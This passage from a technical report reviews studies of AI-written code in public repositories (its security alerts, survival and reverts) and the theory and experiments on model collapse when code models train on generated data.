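| Ruby | Fewer | More |
| TypeScript | Fewer | Similar |
| C++, Java, Python | Fewer | Fewer |

Based on these results, more AI-written code would make the C code in a corpus riskier and the Python code safer. A larger share of alerts in AI-written code than in human-written code also concerned error handling, such as code that detects an error but doesn't handle it. A later model could plausibly learn to write such code, because it often works until an error occurs.

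Agents' pull requests also compare well with people's in Kraishan's data, which end in July 2025. A search for text patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness found at least one match in 2.9 per cent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 per cent of people's. Claude Code was the exception, at 9.5 per cent, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people's. Per line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

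*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) reached a less favourable result. It followed 182 projects that used agents regularly from May 2025 to May 2026. Per line of source code, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many findings from the security scanner Semgrep as human commits did, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. This comparison is probably the best guide to the code now entering repositories, because the tools are newer and the human commits come from the same projects and the same year. Some of the commits counted as human must contain unmarked AI code, which would tend to make the measured gap too small.

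One model could also introduce the same flaw into thousands of projects that have no developers in common. Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects, but they do not say how many templates or projects. They do report that certain flaws are concentrated in code that their detector attributes to AI. The detector flagged as AI-written 50.7 per cent of the samples with one kind of badly escaped output and 43.1 per cent of those with one kind of weak cryptography, although people introduced more than 75 per cent of all the vulnerabilities. These figures are weak evidence of a shared template because the detector produces so many false positives.

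If such templates are common, they could affect training more than their size suggests. A ten-line snippet inside a thousand otherwise different files would survive deduplication, and a model would train on it a thousand times. Searching unrelated repositories for copies of known insecure snippets would directly test whether these templates are common.

### Edits after the code arrives

A crawler that takes the latest version of a project collects AI-written code together with any later corrections. Some of this editing happens before the code is merged. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

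In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) collected 35,361 code comments that mention AI tools, extracted the code that went with nearly all of them, and looked for the first later commit that changed each block. They found one for 12,996 of 35,278 blocks, or 37 per cent. The rest may have changed later or in ways the search missed, but many probably remain in the repository as first committed.

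Of the 8,717 commits left after removing false matches and unclear cases, 2,769 added features, 1,465 refactored or cleaned up code and 1,304 fixed bugs, according to their messages. The first recorded change was therefore about twice as likely to add a feature as to fix a bug. But the messages describe whole commits, and a commit that adds a feature may touch only one line of the AI-written block. People can also rewrite the code and leave the original comment in place, so a file still labelled "generated by ChatGPT" may by then be AI-assisted rather than fully AI-written.

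Tracking individual lines gives a better idea of how much code survives. Xia and Miller found that 75.8 per cent of agents' lines were unchanged at the end of their study, against 65.6 per cent of human lines. But agents' lines were younger on average, so they had had less time to change. To account for age, Xia and Miller calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups of lines change. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The result was 1.11, with a margin of error from 0.85 to 1.45, so they found no clear difference.

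The reasons for the changes differed. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 per cent of agents' lines and 2.7 per cent of human lines. Agents made nearly half of all the changes to agents' lines, so a human may never have edited a "corrected" file. Agents' code also needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged more pull requests without review. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a record of review could be useful for deciding which code to accept.

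Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested these results in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* by analysing the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly all the analyses. Results for Devin, which works more independently, depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, Devin's code was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories. When they accounted for one commit often changing many lines in a project, this was true in only 3, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. They also found that people made most of the changes to agents' code, and that the higher rate of corrective work reported by Xia and Miller depended on how commits were classified.

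Mao and colleagues, by contrast, found more follow-up edits to AI-written code than to human-written code after 30 and 90 days. Their matching may explain part of this difference, because they took the human code from stable periods, when a project was changing little, but didn't limit the AI-written code in the same way.

Findings on reverts, in which developers undo a change completely, are also mixed. Kraishan found that developers reverted 6.1 per cent of Codex's merged pull requests within 90 days, 11.5 per cent of people's and 14.5 per cent of Devin's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that Claude Code's commits had a revert rate 32 per cent lower than that of human commits.

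Most merged AI-written code enters a snapshot corpus close to its original form. A corpus built from commit history would also contain the corrections, so a model could learn from the faulty and repaired versions together.

### Selected samples and outdated tools

Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment are not typical. Al Mujahid and colleagues studied 12,944 repositories, of which 8,349 had no stars. Schreiber and Tippe warn that such comments may come disproportionately from students, beginners or unusually careful documenters. Searches for these comments also return false matches. Al Mujahid and colleagues discarded 7,697 comments, including one where the author was a person named Claude.

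Identifying AI-written code by comments that credit AI also favours one way of working, which is pasting in functions from a chatbot. In the study by Mao and colleagues, commits with such comments were smaller than human ones, which is consistent with pasting. Commits by coding agents tend to be larger. In a small sample in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, the median commit by the agent OpenHands added 52 lines, compared with 28 for the median human commit. Findings about pasted functions may therefore not apply to agents that complete whole tasks.

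Studies of agents have a different problem, because people choose which tasks to give the agents. Codex's low revert rate could reflect good code, easy tasks or both. Comparing work within one repository removes differences between projects but not between tasks. A fair test would randomly assign similar tasks to people and agents, which none of these studies did.

Schreiber and Tippe collected their files in February 2024, and Kraishan's pull requests predate every model now in wide use. Because the tools have since changed, these results are a poor guide to the code that agents write today. They remain relevant to training because old code stays in the archive, and any AI-written code in The Stack v3 came from tools of that period.

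## Mathematical models of training on generated data

If agents and chatbots write many solutions to common tasks and few to unusual ones, later models will train on less of the unusual code. Theorists have studied this feedback loop with models simple enough to solve on paper, and the outcome depends mostly on whether the old data are kept. Models that train only on the previous model's output lose rare patterns and eventually almost all variety. If old data stay in the corpus and people keep adding to it, the loss is usually limited but may not be zero.

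Most of these papers call any model output "synthetic data", even if nobody made it for training. "Generated data" is a clearer name for this wider category.

### Refitting a normal distribution

The simplest example of model collapse uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) instead of a neural network. It starts with n numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. Each round fits a normal distribution to the current numbers, draws n new numbers from the fit and discards the old ones.

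The maximum-likelihood fit is the one that makes the observed numbers most probable. It uses the sample mean m and this variance:

v = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − m)²

On average v is too low, because m comes from the same numbers and so lies closer to them than μ does. The size of the error follows from splitting up the squared distances from the true mean:

Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = Σ (xᵢ − m)² + n(m − μ)²

The left side averages nσ². The last term averages σ², because the mean of n numbers has a variance of σ²/n. That leaves an average of (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by n gives:

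E[v] = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

The same factor applies in every generation, so after k generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵏ × σ². With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent per generation and has halved after 69 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, but the variance still collapses. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that it tends to zero with probability 1, even though its average over all possible runs stays at σ². This happens because the errors multiply. If a quantity grows by half or shrinks by half with equal chance, its average stays the same, but one step of each leaves only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of it. The variance shrinks in most runs, but in a few it grows large enough to keep the average at σ². The number of generations before collapse is roughly proportional to n, so the variance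 collapses more slowly with larger samples.

The mean also drifts, by a random step with variance v/n in each generation. With the corrected estimate, the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point grows without limit, but with the maximum-likelihood estimate, the steps shrink fast enough that this distance never exceeds σ². The best-known theorem on model collapse uses the corrected estimate and concludes that the fitted distribution moves arbitrarily far from the original. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the drifting mean, not the loss of variety, causes this divergence.

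Suresh and colleagues show that the mean eventually settles in any single run, so the divergence exists only in the average over runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by what happens in a single run, because developers of large models cannot afford to train many parallel sequences and average them. By that standard, the loss of variety matters more than the divergence of the average.

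### Sampling, model and optimisation errors

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, separate three sources of error:

- Sampling error arises because a finite sample can miss things. It disappears as the sample grows.
- Model error arises when the model cannot represent the true distribution. A single bell curve fits data with two humps badly, however many data points there are.
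- Optimisation error arises when the training procedure fails to find the best fit that the model could represent.

Refitting a normal distribution to normal data involves only sampling error. Model error alone would arise only in the first generation, because the second model could represent the first one's output exactly. When both kinds of error are present, they can compound.

The settings used to run a model also affect how varied its output is. The temperature setting controls how strongly a model favours likely tokens, and many tools also exclude the least likely ones. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, show that such settings cut off or thin out the tail of a distribution, meaning its many rare items. A coding tool that favours likely tokens in these ways therefore writes less varied code than its model could, and collecting more of that code does not restore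 the variety.

### A rare idiom in 10,000 files

Suppose that 1 of the 10,000 files in a corpus uses an unusual idiom, such as an old but correct way to handle time zones. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 10,000 new files. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the idiom, so the chance that none of them does is:

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

If the new files replace the old ones, the next model never sees the idiom and has no way to learn it. If the idiom survives, it faces the same risk in the next generation. Suresh and colleagues derive a formula for its chances. For an idiom that starts out in λ files, the probability of surviving k generations is approximately:

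1 − exp(−λ × gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

| Files with the idiom at the start | Still present after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

Total collapse, in which every file is the same, takes far longer. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in this kind of model, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of variety. For the amount of text that people have published, that would be trillions of generations. But this formula doesn't describe the loss of rare idioms, many of which disappear in the first few generations.

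If the original files stay in the corpus, the idiom cannot vanish, but it can become rarer. A model that reproduces frequencies accurately will, on average, keep it at 1 in 10,000 files as the corpus grows. If the models never generate it, adding nine batches of 10,000 generated files reduces its share to 1 in 100,000. A later model may then encounter it too rarely to learn it, and developers who train on only part of the corpus may leave out the one file that contains it.

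### The *Nature* experiment

The idea of model collapse became widely known in July 2024, when *Nature* published the paper by Shumailov and colleagues. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the tails of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to that distribution and often has much less variety. They assume in their mathematics that each model trains only on the previous model's output. In *Author Correction*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed a misprint in the paper that had obscured this assumption.

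They also tested the idea on text by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. The fine-tuned model generated the next 64 tokens after each block of 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and so on. They ran each experiment five times.

They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 34 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on real articles lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it again, but Schaeffer and colleagues observe that, in an earlier version of the paper, it levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's perplexity. The later models still predicted the articles much better than the model had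 before fine-tuning.

More of the generated text came to consist of passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, as the theory predicts. But some passages were so odd that the first model would never have produced them, which suggests that errors were also building up.

In a second version of the experiment, each generation's training data included a random 10 per cent of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. The two versions are not fully comparable, because these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. In both versions, the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and produces less varied text than random sampling. Some of the lost variety may therefore come from beam search rather than from repeated training on generated text.

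### Replacing or accumulating data

New text on the internet accumulates alongside old text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared two approaches, replacing the training data in each generation and adding to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of the same size, and the next model trained on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far.

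Errors on the test stories rose from one generation to the next in every setting when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. The larger amount of data under accumulation does not fully explain the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with a purely generated set as large as the accumulated one, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

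GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also generated. The experiment shows that keeping the original dataset is useful even when models wrote it, but it does not test whether human writing has something that generated writing lacks.

Their mathematical result concerns linear regression, which predicts a number from d features with a weighted sum. The true labels contain random noise with variance σ². The first model fits T real examples. It then labels the same inputs again, with fresh noise, and the next model fits those labels. After n generations, the expected error is:

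With replacement: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

With accumulation: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When batch i arrives, it makes up 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the fit only 1/i as far as it would if the model were fit to that batch alone. Squaring that shift gives the term 1/i² in the sum.

For example, let σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, so that the first model has an error of 0.1. After 20 generations, the error is 2.0 if each new batch replaces the previous one and 0.16 if the batches accumulate. Twenty batches of real data would have reduced it to about 0.0045. Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but the 19 generated batches add no information about the true rule and make the model slightly worse than one trained on the first batch alone.

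The proof assumes at least d + 2 examples per batch, uncorrelated features with equal variance, batches of equal size and the same inputs every time. The true rule is linear and least squares finds the best fit, so the model and optimisation errors are both zero. The noise is equally likely to raise or lower a label. Without some such conditions, accumulation can fail. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs distributions for which a maximum-likelihood fit to n real examples is very good, but adding n generated examples and refitting makes it poor with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. The distributions are artificial and the construction changes with n, so the result shows the limits of the theorem more than it predicts what will happen to language models.

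### Lost tails and small shares of generated data

Developers usually expect a model to improve with more data. A scaling law describes how fast it improves, and typically test error falls as a power of the amount of data. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues study what happens to this law when the training data comes from a generator that leaves out rare items.

They assume that the item ranked i in popularity appears with a frequency proportional to i^−β, a pattern common in natural language. Their simplest model only memorises, so it answers correctly if it has seen an item and fails otherwise. If the generator produces only the k most common items, then a model that trains on T generated examples has an error of roughly:

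T^−(β−1)/β + k^−(β−1)

The first term shrinks as the data grow, but the second does not. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the second term is about 0.03, and adding data stops helping at around 32,000 examples. When each model in a chain trains on the previous model's output, each generation adds another term like the second.

If a share π of the training data is real, the plateau ends once T is well above k^β/π, and the error then falls again as if only the real examples counted. With 2 per cent real data, the plateau in this example would last until about 1.6 million examples. Dohmatob and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a much larger model than OPT-125m, on its own continuations of Wikipedia text. Mixing in 2 per cent of the original text greatly reduced the damage.

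In the same model, real data added to fill the gap helps if the examples start just beyond rank k, but examples from much deeper in the tail barely help. For code, this would favour collecting examples of moderately rare libraries and idioms that AI tools have started to use less often, rather than the most obscure ones.

Full recovery depends on each question having one right answer, as with the name of a library function. When several answers are valid, as with the structure of a program, a model trained on a fixed mixture keeps some of the generator's bias.

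A later paper examines such a fixed mixture. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, again use linear regression, but some of the labels now come from a slightly wrong rule. Let s be the share of generated data and c² the average squared difference between the wrong rule's answers and the right ones. With n examples in all and many more examples than features, the error is about:

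σ²d/n + s²c²

More data shrink the first term but not the second, which sets a floor. This is the basis of the claim that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can cause collapse. If s = 0.01 and c² = 1, the floor is 0.0001. With σ² = 1 and d = 10, the first term is larger than that until n reaches 100,000, so a developer with less data would hardly notice the floor. With a synthetic share of 10 per cent, the floor is 0.01 and matters from about 1,000 examples. "Collapse" here means that improvement stops, not that the model starts to produce nonsense.

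Giving generated data less weight does not remove the error floor unless the weight approaches zero. It also requires knowing which data are generated, and the major code corpora don't record this.

Moderate amounts of generated text slowed improvement in a test with a 124-million-parameter language model. Dohmatob and colleagues expected a plateau to follow at larger scale. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a larger study of a single round of training, found no such degradation from mixing natural text with text that a model had rephrased. But textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch raised the error on several kinds of test text. The mismatch c² seems to depend on how the data was generated, and rephrasing real text may keep it small.

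These results do not contradict those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether the error grows without limit, not whether it keeps falling as data are added. In the accumulation example, the error levels off at about 0.16, so it does neither. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level. The researchers who ran that experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, which compares a model with one that had the same amount of natural data. By that standard, accumulation leads to collapse in the regression example.

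### The effect of an acceptance filter

So far the models have trained on everything that earlier models wrote. With code, developers can compile a program, test it or review it first. Let p(c|x) be the probability that a model writes program c for task x, and r(x,c) the probability that an acceptance filter keeps it. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, give the distribution of the accepted programs as:

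p(c|x) × r(x,c) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the share of programs for the task that the filter accepts. It is the same for every program, so the new distribution is proportional to p(c|x) × r(x,c).

Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's attempts at a task are correct, 40 per cent run but give wrong answers, and 20 per cent don't compile. A compiler check removes the last group, and half of what remains is correct. A test suite that accepts every correct program and a tenth of the wrong ones that run keeps 44 per cent of all attempts, and 91 per cent of those are correct. If the next model learned this distribution exactly and its programs went through the same tests, 99 per cent of those kept would be correct. With the compiler check alone, the share would stay at 50 per cent, because the compiler accepts all the correct programs and all the wrong ones that run.

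Each round multiplies the ratio between two programs' frequencies by the ratio of their acceptance rates. Filtering therefore raises quality if the filter accepts good programs more often than bad ones and the model writes enough good programs. It does not by itself protect variety. Tests that accept a rare correct solution as often as a common one leave their ratio unchanged, but sampling error can still remove the rare one. A reviewer who accepts the familiar solution twice as often halves the rare one's relative frequency each round, to 1/32 of its starting value after five rounds. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites similar recent work in which biased selection speeds up collapse. If the model never writes a solution, p(c|x) is zero, so no filter can bring it back.

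A model that judges its own work is a weak filter if it approves everything it writes. If r has the same value for every program the model is likely to produce, it cancels out of the formula, and Song and colleagues prove that training is then identical to training with no filter. They also prove that if an AI reviewer's acceptance probabilities are always within ε of those of a reliable outside check, and the outside check accepts at least a share z of programs for every task, the two resulting distributions differ by at most 2ε/z in total. With ε = 0.02 and z = 0.4, the share of any group of programs could differ by at most five percentage points between the two distributions. The bound does not establish whether the outside check is good enough, and in their experiments every filtered model still ended below its starting score.

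Merging pull requests is a loose filter of this kind. Suppose a fifth of an agent's pull requests were faulty, and reviewers rejected 8 per cent of the total, all of them faulty. About 13 per cent of the merged ones would still be faulty. The formula covers only selection, but reviewers also ask for changes and make their own, and these edits can add code that the model would never have written.

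### Public repositories and the models' assumptions

Public repositories are much closer to accumulation than to replacement, because most old projects stay online and the newest agents' code is a small part of the total. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theorem assumes that errors go in random directions, and a bias toward popular solutions always goes in the same direction.

Suppose that models write a certain idiom half as often as it appears in their training corpus. The first corpus is entirely human-written, and nine new batches of the same size follow, with a new model trained before each. The idiom's share of the tenth corpus then depends on how the data accumulate:

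| Contents of the tenth corpus | Idiom's share, compared with the first corpus |
|---|---|
| Only the newest model's output | 0.2% |
| All earlier data, with only generated code added | 35% |
| All earlier data, with 60% of each new batch human-written | 79% |

The second figure would keep falling, but slowly, to about 11 per cent by the hundredth corpus. Accumulation alone slows this kind of loss but does not stop it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar when they accumulated generated images of faces: the error rose slowly and the images lost details such as glasses. Their language models showed no such decline, but average error over whole stories is a poor measure of how well a model handles rare words.

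New human code does stop the loss. If people write a share α of each batch, and models write the idiom at a fraction ρ of its rate in the corpus, its long-run share relative to the start is:

α / (1 − (1 − α) × ρ)

With α = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, that is 75 per cent. If only a tenth of new code came from people, it would be 18 per cent. An α of 0.6 roughly matches September 2026, when agents drafted just over 40 per cent of GitHub's pull requests, but that share was rising fast. The calculation also assumes that people's coding habits stay the same, but programmers who read a lot of AI-written code may start to write like it.

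*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that training on generated data alone always leads to collapse, and that models stay close to the original distribution only if the amount of generated data is limited. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a set-up closer to code crawling, in which each round includes a fixed share of fresh real data that is not labelled as real. It shows that a single type of error in the training and generation process is enough to make diffusion models, which generate images among other things, drift progressively away from the real data.

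Many different models also contribute to public code, but most of the theory considers a single chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output. In the regression formula, if the generated labels came in equal parts from ten models with independent errors, the errors would partly cancel and c² would fall to a tenth of its value. Errors that the models shared would not cancel. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that a mix of different models reduces knowledge collapse. How much this helps with code is uncertain, because most coding models learned from much the same repositories. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers had examined the long-term effects of models training on each other's outputs.

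Two other differences probably make public code safer than the theory implies. People keep setting new tasks, whereas the regression models repeatedly relabel the same inputs. Newer models also tend to write better code than older ones, so c² may fall over time, while the theory usually uses the same kind of model in every generation.

Schaeffer and colleagues weighed the published results by how realistic their assumptions were. They expected no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They did expect models to lose some rare patterns, but could not estimate how many or how fast. As of March 2025, they knew of no theory that connected the loss of rare patterns to how data accumulate.

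Model developers may also keep less old code than the accumulation model assumes. A crawl of each project's latest version omits code that someone has since rewritten, and a training mix that favours recent files gives old code less weight. Both choices move a corpus some way towards replacement. Adding an older corpus such as The Stack v2 would counteract this.

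## Experiments that retrain code models on their own output

Only a few experiments have trained a model on its own code for several rounds. The models' output got worse, but the experiments were small and lacked the control groups that would show why. In other studies, newer models trained on their own code for a single round, and most improved.

### Five rounds with four models

Song and colleagues ran the largest of the repeated experiments, with four open code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote programs from a fixed pool of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. Each step updates the model's parameters once, using a small batch of examples. The next round started from the retrained model and used only newly written programs. After five rounds, a model had trained for 15,000 steps without any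 new human-written code.

They compared five ways of selecting the programs:

- No filter, which accepts everything.
- A compile check, which rejects programs with syntax errors.
- A length and repetition rule, which rejects programs that are shorter than 50 tokens or too repetitive.
- A perplexity filter, for which the model writes 20,000 programs and keeps the quarter that it finds most predictable.
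- A good-or-bad score, for which the model again writes 20,000 programs and keeps the quarter with the highest value of log P(good) − log P(bad). P(good) and P(bad) are the probabilities that it gives to those two words when asked to judge the program.

The compile check and the length rule are fixed, but the other two filters depend on the model's own evaluations, so they change as the model changes.

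The main benchmark was HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but more tests for each. Without a filter, pass@1 fell for all four models. The number of problems solved is in brackets.

| Model | Before retraining | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 0.171 (28) | 0.092 (15) | 0.073 (12) |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.274 (45) | 0.165 (27) | 0.104 (17) |
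| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.372 (61) | 0.262 (43) | 0.043 (7) |
| Code Llama-7B | 0.287 (47) | 0.183 (30) | 0.134 (22) |

These losses are too large to be due to chance. Qwen2.5-Coder's score also fell on harder problems, dropping from 0.238 to zero on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

### The first round and the missing controls

In every model except Qwen2.5-Coder, about two-thirds or more of the total loss came in the first round, before any repeated training on generated code, when the original model wrote all of the programs. In principle, that round should have done little harm, because a model trained on unlimited samples of its own unaltered output would already match the data and have nothing to learn. The first-round loss must therefore come from factors such as the small sample, the narrow pool of prompts, the settings used to generate the programs or the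 training procedure.

Overtraining is a plausible cause. SantaCoder's training loss in the first round was 0.06, so it gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^−0.06, or 94 per cent. For Code Llama, the probability was 96 per cent. Either the models had nearly memorised the 5,000 programs or the programs were very repetitive. Song and colleagues do not give the batch size, but with 16 programs per batch, 3,000 steps would cover the set almost ten times.

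The paper and its appendices lack an obvious control, which is to train the same models for 3,000 steps on 5,000 human-written programs. If that caused a similar drop, narrow fine-tuning would explain most of the first-round loss, rather than the fact that a model wrote the code. Another control could be to train a model for all 15,000 steps on the first batch of generated programs. Comparing the result with the main experiment would separate the effect of generating new data each round from the effect of training for longer.

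The model that each generation starts from also matters. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), which used ordinary text, describes a design in which each generation starts again from the original pretrained model, so damage can pass between generations only through the data. In the code experiment, damage could also build up in the model's parameters, which would not happen if a developer pretrained each new model from scratch.

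### Filters based on the model's own score

Song and colleagues prove that filtering programs by the model's own score has no effect if that score is constant. For example, suppose a model writes program A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, and accepts each with a probability of 90 per cent. The accepted copies of A, B and C make up 45, 27 and 18 per cent of all attempts. Dividing by the 90 per cent accepted gives 50, 30 and 20 per cent again, so the next model trains on the same distribution as it would without a filter.

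The acceptance rate may differ between tasks, as long as it is the same for all the programs that the model writes for one task. But the proof also assumes that each task's share of the training set is fixed. If developers pooled the accepted programs, the filter would still shift the training set toward tasks with high acceptance rates.

Neither of the self-scoring filters in the experiment meets the theorem's condition, because both rank the programs and discard about three-quarters of them, however high the scores are. A ranking can still be useless if it is unrelated to correctness. For example, if 10 per cent of all the programs were correct, about 10 per cent of the selected ones would be too. Song and colleagues report that the good-or-bad score rose as the programs got worse, and describe the filter as a rubber stamp.

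Yet this filter led to the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. The table shows the scores after round 5, first on HumanEval+ and then on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests.

| Filter | SantaCoder | StarCoder2-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Code Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 / 0.019 | 0.104 / 0.172 | 0.043 / 0.082 | 0.134 / 0.214 |
| Compile check | 0.079 / 0.034 | 0.085 / 0.074 | 0.098 / 0.127 | 0.171 / 0.090 |
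| Length and repetition | 0.061 / 0.069 | 0.092 / 0.098 | 0.085 / 0.098 | 0.110 / 0.132 |
| Perplexity | 0.061 / 0.032 | 0.085 / 0.114 | 0.085 / 0.101 | 0.134 / 0.175 |
| Good-or-bad score | 0.104 / 0.058 | 0.122 / 0.066 | 0.122 / 0.071 | 0.159 / 0.148 |

On MBPP+, the good-or-bad score came last for StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, and StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter at all.

These differences are too unstable to rank the filters. The paper reports 200 attempts per problem, but every HumanEval+ score is a whole number of problems out of 164, as if each model had attempted each problem only once. With one attempt per problem, a score of 0.1 has a standard error of about four problems. The good-or-bad score came first with three models, each time beating the next-best filter by three or four problems. With SantaCoder, it had the worst HumanEval+ score of the five after round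 4 and the best after round 5. The paper describes one check as covering additional runs, but that check lists one run per setting, with the same scores as the main results.

In another test, Song and colleagues randomly reversed some of the compile check's decisions for Qwen2.5-Coder, which solved 74 HumanEval problems before retraining. After five rounds it solved 17 with no reversals, 3 with 5 per cent of decisions reversed, 13 with 10 per cent and 19 with 20 per cent. A filter is unlikely to work better because it makes more mistakes, so much of this variation between single runs is probably chance. The overall decline is much better established than any difference between filters.

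### Valid programs and fresh code

The compile check made far more of the training programs valid, but the models still got worse. With the compile check, 89.8 per cent of Qwen2.5-Coder's training programs in round 5 passed an execution check, compared with 33.4 per cent without any filter. The model's HumanEval+ score still fell from 0.372 to 0.098.

Song and colleagues seem to have used "valid" loosely. In a breakdown of 500 generated programs per setting, they counted a program as passing even if it stopped because a library was missing. With the compile check, 78 per cent of the programs in round 10 stopped for that reason, and only 11.4 per cent ran without an error. Most of the "valid" programs therefore failed before finishing, many probably in their opening lines.

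A compile check also can't tell whether a program gives the right answer, which is what HumanEval+ measures. By round 5 the check rejected only about one in ten of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs, so it hardly changed the training data. In that respect it was close to the theorem's constant score, even though the check didn't depend on the model.

Song and colleagues call the two fixed filters "human-style", but nobody reviewed the programs, and none of the main filters tested whether the programs solved their tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence about code that maintainers merge after reading it and running a test suite.

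Adding a little fresh code did not help either. In one comparison, 250 fresh, verified examples made up 5 per cent of each round's training data. After five rounds the model kept 18.0 per cent of its original score, against 24.7 per cent with execution filtering alone and 36.4 per cent with no filter. In the *Nature* experiment, keeping 10 per cent of the original articles prevented most of the damage, but those articles were of the same kind as the test text, which would have made them especially useful. Because single runs varied so much in the code experiment, its result is weak evidence that fresh code is useless, and it does not show what a larger share would do.

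Song and colleagues offer one explanation for the decline under every filter. They treat each program as a point in a space with many dimensions and assume that each round of retraining stretches or shrinks the cloud of points by a fixed factor in each direction. Suppose the spread stays the same in one direction and is multiplied by 0.8 per round in another. Because variance is the square of spread, the second direction keeps 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its variance after five rounds. The programs then differ from one another in fewer ways. This account is simplified, and they report no measurements of the effect in the retrained models.

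### Rising perplexity over ten generations

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran a longer sequence with a smaller model in *Chasing Shadows*, a study of common mistakes in security research on language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct on 50,000 Python samples and had it generate a new set of the same size. They then trained the next model on that set and repeated the process for ten generations without filtering the generated samples.

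As in the *Nature* experiment, the measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model finds the tokens harder to predict. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Evertz and colleagues used the first fine-tuned model to measure the perplexity of every generation's output. The average and the spread rose over time, so later models wrote code that was less and less like what the first model had learned.

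The rise in the first model's perplexity on later models' output suggests that errors or oddities were accumulating in that output. A loss of variety alone would have lowered perplexity, because the most common kinds of program are easy for the first model to predict. Part of the rise may also come from a mismatch in length, since the models trained on sequences of 128 tokens but generated up to 2,048.

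Evertz and colleagues did not run the generated programs, so the experiment does not show how many of them failed. Perplexity does not show this either, because a faulty program that looks familiar can have a lower perplexity than a correct one in an unusual style. The researchers present the case to illustrate how collapse can happen, not to estimate its size.

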